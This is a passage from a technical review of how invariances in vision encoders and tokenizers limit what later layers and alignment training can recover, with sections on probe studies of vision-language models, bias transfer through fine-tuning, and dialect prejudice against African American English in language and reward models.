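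We can also use the inequality to show that an encoder kept information. If a model with a frozen encoder answers correctly, and could not have guessed the answer from anything else, the encoder's output must have contained the information needed to answer.

The inequality limits how much information a layer can hold, but a later layer can still make that information easier to read. Suppose an encoder outputs two numbers, each +1 or −1, and a tomato is ripe when they match. A linear probe can classify at most three of the four combinations correctly. If the next layer multiplies the two numbers, the product is +1 for every ripe tomato and −1 for every unripe one, so a linear probe on that layer can classify them all correctly. The probe's accuracy rises even though the new layer holds no more information about ripeness. A change in a probe's score between two layers therefore doesn't measure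 how much information the model gained or lost.

### Adding an invariance afterwards

Later stages can easily add an invariance, but they cannot remove a complete one. In *Post-Training Augmentation Invariance*, Eikenberry, Liu and Lee (2025) attached a small network with one hidden layer to a frozen DINOv2 encoder. They trained the small network to give altered copies of a picture nearly the same output while preserving the distances between the representations of unaltered pictures. On STL10, a collection of photographs in ten categories, adding this network raised a linear classifier's accuracy from 71% to 94% on randomly rotated pictures and from 58% to 86% on noisy ones.

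To remove a difference, the added network only has to merge representations that the encoder keeps separate. It would have to split one representation into several to restore a lost difference, and it has no information about which picture belongs to which.

Adding an invariance can still damage the original features. When Eikenberry and colleagues trained the small network with SimCLR's loss instead, the training rearranged the representations so much that those features became unusable.

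### Rotated characters

Rotation is a clear case of information that is present but unused. Qiu, Meurer and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Richness or Geometric Reasoning?*, showed models two pictures and asked whether rotating the first could produce the second. It could in half the pairs, and in the rest the second picture showed something else. The written characters came from 50 scripts, some familiar, such as Greek, and others rare or invented. Nine people judged 60 pairs of characters without a mistake.

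The table gives the models' accuracy for rotations of 10° to 90°, where guessing would give 50%.

| Model | Photographs | Sketches of objects | Printed English letters | Characters from 50 scripts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 98.9% | 95.6% | 74.3% | 75.6% |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 94.7% | 90.3% | 89.3% | 76.9% |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 82.1% | 76.0% | 65.8% | 56.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 83.7% | 73.1% | 52.7% | 54.2% |
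| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 57.4% | 53.4% | 51.1% | 50.7% |

GPT-5.2 was almost perfect on photographs and reached 99.5% when the researchers used only quarter and half turns. OpenAI and Google have since released stronger models, so the table does not show what the best current models can do.

The researchers then trained linear probes on four encoders to identify which of nine angles separated a character from its rotated copy. On scripts the probes had not seen, they were right 78.3% of the time with SigLIP, 83.1% with CLIP, 83.3% with Qwen2.5-VL-7B's encoder and 93.3% with DINOv2. Guessing would give 11.1%. Yet Qwen2.5-VL-7B recognised only 2.0% of rotated characters as rotations, because it almost always answered "no".

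Unlike the models, the probes were given only true rotations and never had to reject a different character. Their success shows that the encoders record the angle, but not that they record everything needed for the comparison.

A fine-tuning experiment gives stronger evidence. Qiu and colleagues froze Qwen2.5-VL-7B's encoder and trained the language model on 3,729 sketches with simple descriptions, such as "The image shows a sketch of a dog", and no questions about rotation. On new sketches, the share of rotated pairs that the model recognised rose from 12.7% to 81.5%, and it still rejected every pair that did not match. Because the encoder was frozen, its output must already have contained enough information to answer these questions. But the model may have learned to name both objects and compare the names, which would not help it with an unfamiliar character.

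The wording of the question also caused part of the failure. When Qwen2.5-VL-32B was given two statements to choose between, its accuracy on printed letters rose from 52.6% to 90.5%. On the 50 scripts it rose only from 52.0% to 65.3%, and the model accepted most pairs of different characters as rotations. Changing the wording made little difference to Gemini-2.5-Pro.

Qiu and colleagues conclude that models depend on recognising what a picture shows and do badly when the shapes are unfamiliar. Gemini's results fit this conclusion well, but GPT-5.2 did no better on printed English letters than on the 50 scripts.

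### When a different answer is correct

Before asking where a model lost a difference, we need to know that it missed one. A drop in accuracy on altered pictures doesn't always show this. Saxena, Suglia and Minervini (2026), in *VLM-RobustBench*, applied 49 kinds of alteration to the pictures in two benchmarks. On MMBench, a general test of perception and reasoning, flipping the pictures vertically lowered average accuracy more than 39 of 42 kinds of severe distortion did. They take this to suggest that the models have strong expectations about which way up things are.

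But their formula compares the model's answer about the altered picture with the right answer for the original. If a cup is above a plate, a vertical flip puts it below, and a model that answers "below" gets no credit. If 10 of 100 questions depend on what is above what, a perfect model would appear to lose 10 points after the flip, while a model that could not detect flips might lose none. Colour inversion, which lowered accuracy on MMBench by 10.1 points, has the same problem, because it turns a red car cyan.

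Some of the drop is probably real error, since upside-down text is harder to read and many questions have the same answer either way up. To find out how much, researchers would have to write new answers for the flipped pictures or use only questions whose answers stay the same.

Other tests require the model to detect a flip. In *Large Vision Models Can Solve Mental Rotation Problems*, Mason, Gjølbye and colleagues (2025) used pairs of pictures in which the second showed either the same object from another angle or its mirror image. A model that treats mirror images as the same cannot tell these two cases apart.

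### Following information through the model

Mason and colleagues tested every layer of several encoders with small classifiers, using block figures, words and scenes with fruit. The classifiers usually did better on the middle layers than on the last ones. For the fruit scenes and for block figures turned only sideways, most encoders lost the information towards the last layers, but DINOv3 kept it. For block figures turned freely, the classifiers had some success only with the largest DINOv3, and only around layer 18.

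DINOv3 learned from flipped copies of its training pictures, which should encourage it to ignore mirroring, yet its final layers still distinguished mirrored words from rotated ones. DINOv2 kept this information only in earlier layers. Similarly, in SimCLR, rotation was much easier to detect before the projection head than after it. A developer with the whole encoder can therefore read a middle layer, but a customer who receives only the final representation may be unable to recover what the last layers dropped.

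In many vision-language models, a small projection network converts the encoder's output into a form the language model can use. In *Response Wide Shut?*, Chandhok, Fan and colleagues (2025) trained linear probes at each stage. The table shows their results for the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaVA-1.5.

| Task | Probe on encoder | Probe after projection | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday objects | 98.0% | 97.5% | 93.6% |
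| Dog breeds and bird species | 92.1% | 88.0% | 27.3% |
| Counting from one to four | 93.0% | 94.0% | 81.0% |
| Above, below, left or right | 50.2% | 51.0% | 63.0% |

The breeds and species are a clear case of an unused difference. The probes' advantage over the model is not explained just by their having labelled examples to learn from, which the model lacked when answering. A probe trained in the same way on the language model's output reached only 30.0%, so the information had become hard to extract by that stage. Only 0.17% of LLaVA's fine-tuning examples concerned dog breeds, and Chandhok and colleagues suggest that this was too little training for the language model. With the related LLaVA-NeXT, accuracy on dog breeds rose from 31.0% to 49.4% as the language model grew from 7 to 34 billion parameters, but a probe on the encoder still scored about 91%.

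For position, by contrast, the answers were more accurate than the probes. The 13-billion-parameter version of LLaVA reached 74.0%, while the probe on its encoder scored 50.5%. A language model that saw no pictures scored 25.6%, about the same as guessing, so LLaVA must have got its correct answers from the encoder's output. Chandhok and colleagues conclude that the encoder loses information about position, but by the data-processing inequality, such a loss can't explain the low probe scores. The probes probably missed the information because they averaged over all the patches, which discards much of the evidence about where things are.

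In *Visual Representations inside the Language Model*, Liu, Kamath and colleagues (2025) examined the vectors that a language model stores for each part of a picture. In LLaVA-OneVision, these vectors became better at outlining objects up to about layer 15 and then got much worse. At their best, they did better on all six tests than the representation that entered the language model. This is consistent with the inequality, because the language model can make existing information easier to read, and the researchers also picked the best vectors from many.

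They also found signs of loss in the encoder, SigLIP, which LLaVA's developers had fine-tuned along with the rest of the model. The original SigLIP did better on all six tests than the fine-tuned version, which was measured after the projection. On matching points between two pictures, for example, the original scored 41.6 and the fine-tuned version scored 36.9. Training the model to talk about pictures may have made some visual detail harder to use, although the projection could also be responsible. Liu and colleagues found that, for a third of the questions about artistic style in one benchmark, the language model held the right information but did not give the right answer.

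### Repairing the comparison of two pictures

A model can also fail in different ways on similar tasks. Zhang (2026), in *Seen but Unsaid*, marked a point or shape in one picture and asked six models which of four options in a second picture matched it. These models encode each picture separately, so only the language model can compare the two pictures.

When the shapes were exact copies of random squiggles, Qwen3-VL-8B chose correctly 41% of the time. A probe at the position where the model produces its answer was right 64% of the time. Zhang then removed the signal the probe used, or made it up to four times as strong, and the model's accuracy changed by at most 0.2 percentage points. The language model had compared the shapes, but its answer did not depend on the result the probe detected.

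The gap between probe and answer also appeared for shapes a person could easily name, and its size differed from the gap for squiggles by only 1.8 points. Names improved the comparison itself and the answers by similar amounts, so giving a model words for what it sees may help without closing the gap.

The models failed at an earlier stage when they had to match corresponding parts of different objects, such as the same body part on two different animals. The probe at the answer position did no better than Qwen3-VL-8B itself, at about 43%. A readout at the relevant points in the two pictures scored 16.3 points higher than a probe at the answer position, though it had an advantage because Zhang supplied the locations of those points. Still, the result suggests that the language model had the information about each part but did not combine it.

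Zhang traced the comparison to 32 attention heads, the components that let one part of the input draw on another. Scrambling which parts of the first picture these heads attended to lowered accuracy by up to 32 points on exact copies and on matching locations in the same scene. Doing the same to other heads lowered it by at most 7 points. Zhang then trained only the selected heads on 2,000 examples.

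| What training changed | Qwen3-VL-8B | InternVL3.5-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 43.0% | 35.4% |
| Random heads in the same layers | 67.7% | 58.4% |
| The selected heads | 71.2% | 60.5% |
| Attention in all layers | 79.2% | 72.8% |

Training the selected heads changed about 0.02% of the parameters and left the encoder unchanged, so most of this failure came from the model not using information it already had. The gains carried over to other sets of pictures. But training random heads worked nearly as well, and small changes across all layers worked better, so developers would not need to find the right heads to repair the fault. The repair also lowered InternVL's accuracy on exact copies of squiggles from 52.6% to 36.6%.

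### Weak encoders

A language model can make up for some weaknesses in an encoder. In *LLMs Can Compensate for Deficiencies in Visual Representations*, Takishita, Gala and colleagues (2025) tested whether LLaVA-1.5 and similar models could identify parts of animals and people, such as a cat's ear. An ear is hard to recognise without the rest of the cat, so some stage of the model has to combine the patches that show the ear with those around it.

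Blocking this combining in the language model alone made little difference, because CLIP's encoder had already done it. When the researchers blocked it in the encoder alone, the language model did it instead, which recovered most of the lost ability. Ability dropped by a large amount only when they blocked it in both.

This is consistent with the data-processing inequality. The blocked encoder still passed on the other patches, so the language model could combine them itself. If the encoder had erased the cat's ear from every patch, the language model could only have guessed that the cat had ears. Such guesses are often right, but they fail in unusual cases, like a cat that has lost an ear.

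Developers who can retrain the encoder have more options. *un2CLIP*, by Li and colleagues, starts from an image generator that another team had trained to reconstruct pictures from CLIP's representations. If CLIP's representation leaves out which way a dog faces, the generator may draw it facing the wrong way. *un2CLIP* freezes the generator and trains the encoder to make the generator's reconstructions more accurate. This approximates increasing the mutual information between the picture and its representation, which the stages after the encoder cannot increase.

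The retraining took 15 to 32 hours on eight graphics processors and used no captions. Building LLaVA-1.5 on the new encoder raised its score on questions about CLIP-blind pairs from 24.7% to 31.3%. DIVA, an earlier method that also uses an image generator, reached the same score, and another, GenHancer, reached 30.7%. The retraining also raised the encoder's average score for outlining objects from 30.8 to 34.3 with the best outlining method tested.

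These gains are modest, and not every score improved. In the separate test of CLIP without a language model, one version of the retrained encoder went from two correct pairs out of 15 to none on orientation. The researchers also found that better reconstruction does not guarantee a more useful encoder. When they trained the generator along with the encoder, reconstruction improved slightly, but the score on CLIP-blind pairs was 27.4%, compared with 32.6% when they trained only the encoder.

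### Will larger models solve the problem?

If the later stages fail mainly because they cannot translate what the encoder provides, larger models might learn to translate better. Some researchers expect vision and language models to converge on equivalent representations as they improve. *Persistent Representational Misalignment Induces Vision-Language Model Failures* (Gideoni, Gelberg and colleagues, 2026) argues that the models will not converge, because pictures and text contain different information.

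Their argument concerns linear maps, which many models use to connect an encoder to a language model. Suppose a vision model represents four concepts as 1, 2, 3 and 4, and a language model represents them as (1, 1), (2, 1), (3, 2) and (4, 2). In the vision model the fourth concept is four times the first, so a linear map that sends 1 to (1, 1) must send 4 to (4, 4), not to the language model's (4, 2). An exact linear map exists only if every such relation in the first set of representations also holds in the second.

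Real representations fail this test. Two photographs of city buildings had a similarity of 0.96, but their captions had a similarity of 0.44. Two photographs of small birds on branches had a similarity of −0.06, but their captions had a similarity of 0.97. On analogies such as "Paris is to France as London is to the UK", every text model ranked the right answer in its top ten more than 75% of the time, while every vision model did so less than 45% of the time. Some of that gap is probably because countries are hard to photograph.

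Gideoni and colleagues predict that the mismatch will persist at any scale, even with more complex connections, but the mathematics rules out only exact linear maps. A language model also has many nonlinear layers that can continue the translation, and GPT-5.2's results on rotated photographs show that some failures of smaller models disappear in stronger ones.

Even if the mismatch were permanent, the encoder might still have kept the information. In one experiment, a vision-language model failed to recognise a concept that its encoder and its language model had each learned, because the concept was missing from the training examples that paired images with text. This could explain why LLaVA does poorly on dog breeds. The result also suggests that developers can correct particular failures by adding paired examples, even if a larger model trained on the same examples would still fail.

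## Can fine-tuning and alignment training undo these choices?

Fine-tuning can correct a fault a model acquired in pretraining. It works best when the new data contains counterexamples to the fault and the training changes the part of the model that causes it. Ordinary alignment training seems to lack such counterexamples for at least one fault, prejudice against people who write in African American English (AAE).

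Two studies of image models seem to disagree. One found that biases from pretraining survive fine-tuning, and the other found that small changes to the fine-tuning data correct them.

### Biases that survive

Salman, Jain and colleagues (2022), in *When does Bias Transfer in Transfer Learning?*, planted a bias in ImageNet by adding a yellow square to some of its dog pictures. They pretrained networks on the altered dataset, then fine-tuned them on other datasets in which no picture had the square. When they added the square to test pictures that the networks had classified correctly, the networks pretrained with the square misclassified more of them than networks pretrained without it.

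The bias was stronger when the researchers retrained only the last layer than when they retrained every layer. Most of these tests used ResNet-18. When the researchers retrained every layer of models with other designs, less of the bias survived.

A simple model shows why a bias can survive. Suppose a classifier tells tomatoes from peppers using two inputs: shape, which is 1 for a tomato and −1 for a pepper, and the square, which is 1 if present and 0 if not. Pretraining has left a weight of 0.5 on shape and 2 on the square. For a picture with inputs x and label y (1 for a tomato, 0 for a pepper), each training step changes the weights by

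change = −(p − y) × x

where p is the predicted probability of a tomato. (The formula normally includes a step size, which is 1 here.) For a tomato without the square, p is 0.62, so the weight on shape rises by 0.38. The weight on the square stays at 2, because its input is 0. It will stay there however long training continues, unless some pictures contain the square. For a pepper with the square, p is 0.82, and one step cuts the weight on the square from 2 to 1.18.

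In a deep network, the same parameters help process many features, so training can disturb a bias even when the training data contains no examples of it. That may be why retraining all the layers weakened the bias.

Salman and colleagues found the same problem with more natural cues. They trained a network to tell dogs from cats using pictures in which people usually appeared with the dogs and never with the cats. After fine-tuning on pictures without people, the network was still more likely to label a picture "dog" if it contained a person. They also tested networks pretrained on ordinary ImageNet pictures, which include a category for chain-link fences. After these networks were fine-tuned on CIFAR-10, which has no such category, drawing a chain pattern over the pictures made them more likely to predict particular classes. The pattern did not have this effect on networks trained only on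 CIFAR-10. A developer who checked only the fine-tuning data would have no reason to suspect the problem.

Removing a sensitive topic from the fine-tuning data may not help either. Baksi, Singh and Joshi (2024), in *Downstream bias mitigation is all you need*, fine-tuned BERT to detect toxic comments. Deleting comments that mentioned identity words such as "gay" reduced bias against those words in a network with no pretraining, but not in the pretrained model. When the task was to identify people's occupations from their biographies, deleting 75 words closely associated with gender did reduce the pretrained model's bias.

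### Biases that new data corrects

Wang and Russakovsky (2023), in *Overwriting Pretrained Bias with Finetuning Data*, retrained every layer of pretrained networks and changed the mix of the fine-tuning data. They pretrained a network to tell men from women, then fine-tuned it on 1,024 faces to recognise attributes such as earrings. For 7 of 11 attributes, the network ended up no more biased than the most biased of three networks pretrained on other attributes. It was more biased for the other four, but the difference disappeared with enough fine-tuning data. About 512 pictures were enough for earrings, and about 4,096 for bags under the eyes.

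The researchers then tried to correct the bias by fine-tuning a network pretrained with MoCo on different mixes of a fixed number of pictures. In the test data, women made up 20% of the people with bags under their eyes, so a network could use gender as a clue. The bias score is the false alarm rate for women minus the rate for men. AUC is the chance that the network scores a random face with the attribute higher than a random face without it.

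| Women's share of training faces with bags under the eyes | AUC | Bias |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.88 | −0.46 |
| 30% | 0.88 | −0.27 |
| 40% | 0.85 | −0.05 |

At first, the false alarm rate was 46 percentage points higher for men than for women. Raising women's share to 40% nearly removed this gap and lowered the AUC by 0.03. Reweighting the existing pictures only reduced the gap to 17 points, with an AUC of 0.86.

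Part of the original gap probably came from the fine-tuning data, because most of the faces with bags under their eyes belonged to men. The experiment therefore shows that developers can reduce the total bias, but not how much of that reduction was in the bias the network inherited from pretraining.

Wang and Russakovsky also studied pretraining data that under-represents some versions of an object, using Dollar Street, a geographically diverse collection of photographs of objects. A network pretrained on ImageNet, whose pictures come mostly from richer regions, recognised 8.4% of the Dollar Street objects after fine-tuning on 128 pictures, a tenth of them from Dollar Street. A network pretrained on a more diverse collection recognised 13.1%. Replacing about 13 of the 128 pictures with more from Dollar Street raised the ImageNet network's score to 21.7%. Adding a few relevant examples therefore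 helped more than using more diverse pretraining data, although the network still missed almost four in five objects.

Such small changes were not always enough. In similar tests with faces, raising the share of the neglected type from 10% to 30% of the relevant examples made up for the gap in pretraining in 6 of 12 cases with 128 pictures and in 8 of 12 with 1,024.

### Why the two studies differ

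Wang and Russakovsky suggest that freezing layers led Salman and colleagues to a different conclusion. That explains only part of the difference, because Salman and colleagues also found biases that survived when they retrained every layer. The content of the fine-tuning data mattered too. In one test, they added the yellow square to fine-tuning pictures at random, so that it no longer predicted anything.

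| Yellow square in the fine-tuning data | Only the last layer retrained | All layers retrained |
|---|---|---|
| Never appears | Bias survives | Bias survives but is weaker |
| Appears at random | Some bias survives | Bias disappears |

The studies agree when we compare experiments with similar setups. Wang and Russakovsky retrained all the layers and used examples that weakened the misleading link, so their experiment belongs in the bottom right of the table.

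Fine-tuning can sometimes correct a network even when most of its layers are frozen. Wang and Russakovsky cite work in which retraining only the last layer on about 130,000 faces overcame misleading cues. The last layer can learn to disregard a cue if the frozen layers represent it separately from the useful features. If they mix the two, the last layer can't discard the cue without losing some of the useful features.

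Developers of language models also choose what to put in their fine-tuning data. Baksi and colleagues found that the make-up of this data explained more of BERT's bias after fine-tuning than the bias measured in the pretrained model did. Alignment training is also fine-tuning, so its effect on a bias should depend on whether its examples address that bias.

### Judging people by their dialect

Since at least 1960, sociolinguists have studied prejudice by playing people recordings of the same message in two languages or accents and asking what the speakers are like. Because the content is the same, any difference in the answers reflects attitudes to how the speakers talk. Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues adapted this technique to language models in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (2024) and called their version matched-guise probing.

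They took 2,019 tweets in AAE and versions of them in Standard American English (SAE). One pair contrasts "I be so happy" with "I am so happy". They put each version into a prompt such as "a person who says … tends to be" and measured how probable the model found words such as "intelligent" or "lazy" as the next word. A trait's association with AAE is

q = average of ln [ P(trait after the AAE text) / P(trait after the SAE text) ]

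If the probability of "lazy" is 0.004 after every AAE text and 0.002 after every SAE text, q is ln 2, or about 0.69. If dialect had no effect on the model's probabilities, q would be 0 for every trait. The researchers also used unmatched tweets, which are more realistic but give less control because they differ in meaning as well as dialect.

The prompts never mentioned race, so Hofmann and colleagues call the resulting stereotypes covert. They measured overt stereotypes by naming the racial group. The 12 models they tested, which included versions of GPT-2 and GPT-4, associated AAE with mostly negative traits. In hypothetical trials where the only evidence was a text by the defendant, the models convicted 68.7% of the time when the text was in AAE and 62.1% when it was in SAE.

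To see whether alignment training helped, the researchers compared GPT-3 with GPT-3.5, which OpenAI had also trained on human feedback. They used a scale from −2 (very negative) to 2 (very positive) to rate the traits that each model associated most strongly with African Americans or with AAE.

| Stereotypes | GPT-3 | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Overt (race named) | 0.22 | 1.05 |
| Covert (dialect only) | −1.15 | −1.03 |

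Overt stereotypes were much more positive in GPT-3.5 than in GPT-3, while the change in covert ones was too small to distinguish from chance. Hofmann and colleagues point out that common feedback datasets contain no examples that would teach a model to treat speakers of African American English and Standardized American English equally. But the two models may differ in other ways too, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of human feedback.

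### What preference training changes

In *Aligning to What?*, Barnhart, Akbarian Bafghi and colleagues (2025) did their own alignment training on Llama 3 8B so they could compare the same model before and after. They used three methods. DPO and ORPO train a model directly on pairs of answers, one preferred to the other. RLOO has the model write its own answers and rewards those that a separate reward model scores highly. The preference data came from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness collection.

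Before this training, Llama 3 associated both very negative and very positive traits with AAE, and neutral traits with SAE. None of the three methods changed this pattern much, and neither training three times as long nor using two other preference datasets removed it. Mistral 7B started with a different pattern, which DPO also left largely unchanged. Overt associations changed more easily.

The table shows how far DPO moved the association scores for personality traits. The first number is the average change, and the number in brackets is the standard deviation across traits.

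| Model and training | Covert, matched tweets | Covert, unmatched tweets | Overt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, DPO | 0.175 (0.031) | −0.026 (0.201) | −0.365 (0.232) |
| Llama 3, instructions first, then DPO | 0.053 (0.005) | 0.044 (0.005) | −0.032 (0.005) |
| Llama 3, DPO on preferences in AAE | 0.157 (0.020) | 0.257 (0.079) | 0.007 (0.014) |
| Mistral, DPO | 0.044 (0.003) | −0.028 (0.007) | −0.116 (0.029) |

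How much the change in score varies between traits matters more than the average change. If training adds 0.175 to every trait's score, "lazy" and "brilliant" rise together and the stereotype stays the same. DPO changed Llama 3's scores by almost the same amount for every trait with matched tweets, but with unmatched tweets its effect varied between traits almost as much as when the prompt named a race. The evidence that covert associations are harder to change is therefore clearer for matched tweets.

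The third row tests whether the problem is simply a lack of AAE in the training data. The researchers used GPT-3.5 to translate about 75,000 preference examples into AAE, but the model's overall pattern of associations persisted. The translated examples teach a model which answers people prefer, but none of them counters the prejudice by showing that two people who say the same thing in different dialects are equally intelligent.

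Barnhart and colleagues used LoRA, which freezes a model's original parameters and trains a small number of extra ones. They acknowledge that training the whole model might change the biases more. They also tested Llama 3 Instruct, Meta's own version, which had much more alignment training. On matched tweets, its associations depended least on how positive or negative a trait was, but it associated most traits of every kind more with SAE. More training therefore changed the covert associations but didn't make the model treat the dialects alike.

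### Reward models and dialect

Alignment training can also add a preference for SAE if the reward model has one. In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) tested 17 reward models on 1,843 prompts, each with a better and a worse answer. They used a rule-based program to translate the prompts and answers into AAE, then counted how often each model scored the better answer higher. Accuracy was 4 percentage points lower in AAE on average, and the drop was statistically significant for 12 of the models.

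Some of the mistakes could affect safety. One reward model correctly preferred a refusal when a prompt in SAE asked for the PIN of a partner's phone, but preferred an answer that gave the PIN when the prompt was in AAE.

All 17 reward models also scored SAE answers higher than AAE answers to the same AAE prompt. Training a language model to maximise these scores would push it towards answering in SAE, whichever dialect the user wrote in.

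Reward models' preference for SAE may partly reflect the quality of the translations. In earlier tests of the translation program, AAE speakers rated its output 4.7 out of 5 for preserving meaning but only 3.0 for sounding natural. Mire and colleagues also used reward models to score 2,365 pairs of human-written texts without prompts. Six models favoured the SAE versions, nine favoured the AAE versions and two showed no significant preference. *The Dialect Tax* also found that reward models had no consistent preference between the dialects.

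### Newer models

Two studies from 2026 found that the prejudice persists in newer models, though one found it fairly weak. Abdullah and Orji (2026), in *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions*, used matched-guise probing on ten models with public parameters. They asked about the speaker as a possible tenant, neighbour or roommate. On average, the models gave negative adjectives about 17% more probability after AAE than after SAE. The difference appeared in all ten models for roommates and in nine for neighbours, but it averaged only about 3% for tenants.

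To see how much difference a trivial change could make, the researchers replaced the dialect texts with harmless preferences, such as liking red or blue. The differences between dialects were only modestly larger than the differences between these preferences. The associations were also sometimes incoherent. For roommates, AAE raised the probability of both "dirty" and "clean". The study shows that the prejudice exists in these models, but it doesn't show how alignment training affected it because it did not compare models before and after that training.

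Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026), in *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, tested Llama 3.1 8B, DeepSeek-V3 and a small GPT-4 model, all of which had gone through alignment training. The models rated tweets from 1 to 5 on 12 traits, such as politeness, and rated tweets in African American English less favourably than Standard American English versions with the same meaning. The gap was usually small or moderate when the models rated each tweet separately, but larger when they saw both versions together. An employer who used such a model to compare two applicants might therefore get more biased results than a test of single texts would suggest.

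Telling the models which dialect each tweet was in did not remove the bias, and often increased it in side-by-side comparisons. This seems to contradict Hofmann and colleagues' finding that alignment training makes overt stereotypes positive, but they named a racial group, while Kondapally and colleagues named a dialect. A model may have learned to describe African Americans positively without learning to treat AAE fairly.

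### Training for equal treatment

Kondapally and colleagues then trained Llama 3.1 8B on the counterexamples that ordinary alignment training lacks. They recorded its rating of each SAE tweet and fine-tuned it to give the AAE version the same rating. If it had rated the SAE version 4 for intelligence and the AAE version 3, the target for both became 4. They used the SAE ratings because these were less negative. They then tested the model on pairs it had not trained on.

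When the fine-tuned model rated tweets separately, the measured gap shrank for half of the 12 traits and grew for others. Side-by-side ratings also gave mixed results. Instructing the model to be fair, without further training, sometimes worked better than fine-tuning, but its results varied more with prompt wording and from run to run.

The measure makes these results hard to interpret. The researchers used Cohen's d, which is the average difference between the two ratings divided by the standard deviation of the differences. Suppose the average difference is 0.4 with a standard deviation of 1 before fine-tuning, and 0.2 with a standard deviation of 0.25 afterwards. The average difference has halved, but d has doubled from 0.4 to 0.8. So the actual gap may have shrunk for some of the traits that got worse by this measure.

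This experiment is modest evidence that training can reduce covert prejudice. It covered one fairly small model, used LoRA and only partly equalized the model's ratings. The failures of ordinary alignment training are even weaker evidence that no training could succeed, because that training did not aim at equal treatment. A stronger experiment would train all of a model's parameters on many kinds of judgment, including side-by-side comparisons, and then test the model on judgments it was not trained on.

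### When a model should notice dialect

A model should ignore a person's dialect when judging their intelligence, but not always when continuing their writing. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) reports that six models with 14 to 70 billion parameters tend to switch to Standard American English. After the words "But I ain't doing no dishes", five of the six preferred the continuation "I'm going to stay in my room" to "Imma stay in my room". If the writer wants to keep their dialect, the models have failed to act on a difference that matters.

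The difference was still present inside the models, so the researchers could use it to change their behaviour. They took 7,000 pairs of texts and subtracted each model's internal state for the SAE version from its state for the AAE version. The average gave a direction, v, that represents the dialect. To find where the preference arose, they added noise to the AAE features of a text, restored the original state at one layer at a time, and measured how the preferred continuation changed. They then chose the four layers that did most to favour AAE, and changed the internal state h at each of them to

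h′ = h + βwv

Here β sets the overall strength of the change, and w gives more weight to the layers that matter most. This technique, called activation steering, leaves the model's parameters unchanged. It moved the models about twice as far towards matching the writer's dialect as the best alternative did, and largely preserved their fluency in SAE. The alternatives included changing the prompt and fine-tuning with LoRA.

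Erasing dialect from a model's representations would prevent it from judging speakers by their dialect, but would also leave it unable to continue a text in African American English (AAE). Training the model to judge speakers of different dialects equally, while leaving dialect in its representations, avoids this problem.

### From prejudice to erased differences

In the studies of prejudice against speakers of AAE, the models respond to a difference they should ignore, so training has to stop them from using information they already have. When a model's representation has erased a difference, training has to supply the missing information. If the encoder is frozen and the later stages have no other access to the input, training only those stages cannot do this, by the data-processing inequality. Therefore, whether or not alignment training reduces dialect prejudice, the result doesn't show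 whether training can restore an erased difference.

Vision-language models also seem to need relevant examples. If a model's encoder keeps the colour of tomatoes but its language model has never learned to judge ripeness, alignment training on polite and harmless answers is unlikely to teach it. Training on a few thousand pictures of tomatoes graded for ripeness could. If the encoder had discarded colour, retraining it on the same pictures could teach it to keep colour. Less relevant examples are occasionally enough. In experiments by Qiu and colleagues, training on simple descriptions of sketches also taught a model to recognise rotated sketches.

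The gap between overt and covert stereotypes also suggests that developers have to test a model's behaviour directly. Asking a model whether African Americans are intelligent does not show how it will judge somebody who writes in African American English. Similarly, a vision-language model may correctly explain that tomatoes redden as they ripen and still be unable to tell a red tomato from a green one.

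### Comparing different pretraining choices

None of these studies pretrains versions of a model that differ in an invariance and then gives them all the same alignment training. The closest is *Variation of Gender Biases in Visual Recognition Models Before and After Finetuning* (Ranjit, Ray and colleagues, 2023), which compares image models with different pretraining objectives. Three of the models are ResNet-50 networks pretrained on the same ImageNet pictures, one with labels and the other two with contrastive methods, MoCo and SimCLR.

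The researchers measured how similar each model's representations were for pairs of categories, such as pictures of surfboards and pictures of women. They then fine-tuned the models and measured again. Their "bias transfer score" is the rank correlation between the two sets of similarities. It is 1 if fine-tuning leaves the similarities in the same order, and lower if the order changes.

Models pretrained with labels on large collections tended to keep more of their original associations than the self-supervised models did, so the pretraining objective may affect how easily later training can change a model. However, the labelled model that the researchers single out was trained on about 20 million pictures and the self-supervised ones on about one million, so the amount of data may explain part of the difference. Fine-tuning on larger collections was also more likely to introduce new gender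 associations. The score measures a model's representations, not its answers, and none of the models went through alignment training.

A direct test would start with encoders that differ only in their augmentations, like the three that Ericsson and Gouk trained. Researchers could connect each to the same language model and give all three systems identical alignment training, once with the encoder frozen and once with it trainable. They could then ask the systems questions that depend on colour or position, and probe the encoders before and after training. If the differences between the systems disappeared only when the encoders could change, freezing the encoders would be what prevented alignment training from removing them. If the differences persisted in both cases, researchers could add examples about colour and position to the alignment data to see whether the original data was the cause.

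Alignment training cannot restore what a tokenizer's normalisation removes from text. Whether models with different tokenizers would still handle dialects and misspellings differently after the same alignment training is an open question. The 14 models of Altıntaş and colleagues, which differ in their tokenizers, would be a good starting point for testing this.

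## How can invariances be chosen, tested and disclosed?

To correct a finished model, developers need relevant examples, and they also have to retrain the encoder if it has erased a difference. They can avoid some of this work by imposing fewer invariances in pretraining. They can train text models on bytes, and for image models they can either keep the usual augmentations and change the objective or drop most of the augmentations.

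### Predicting the alteration

*Improving Transferability of Representations via Augmentation-Aware Self-Supervision* keeps the usual matching task and adds another. A small extra network receives the representations of two altered copies and has to predict how their alterations differed. If the program set the brightness of one copy to 0.7 and of the other to 0.4, the right answer is 0.3. The extra network can only work this out if the representations contain some trace of brightness. The total loss is

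total loss = matching loss + λ × prediction loss

where λ sets the weight of the new task. The two losses pull in different directions, but they act at different places. The matching loss applies after the projection head, which can drop brightness, while the prediction loss applies to the encoder's own output.

This training greatly improved a small network's results on flowers. The researchers also used it with a larger network, ResNet-50, and two self-supervised methods. Accuracy rose on 10 of 11 tasks with each method. It fell by 0.7 points on cars with one method and by 1.7 points on aircraft with the other. The representations also kept more information about position, and with SimSiam, one of the two methods, the error in locating birds in pictures fell by 27%.

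The extra network adds very little computation to training. But it preserves only the information that developers train it to predict, and they must be able to describe the alteration in numbers, which is easy for a change in brightness but hard when an image generator has redrawn the picture.

### Keeping a difference in one space and dropping it in another

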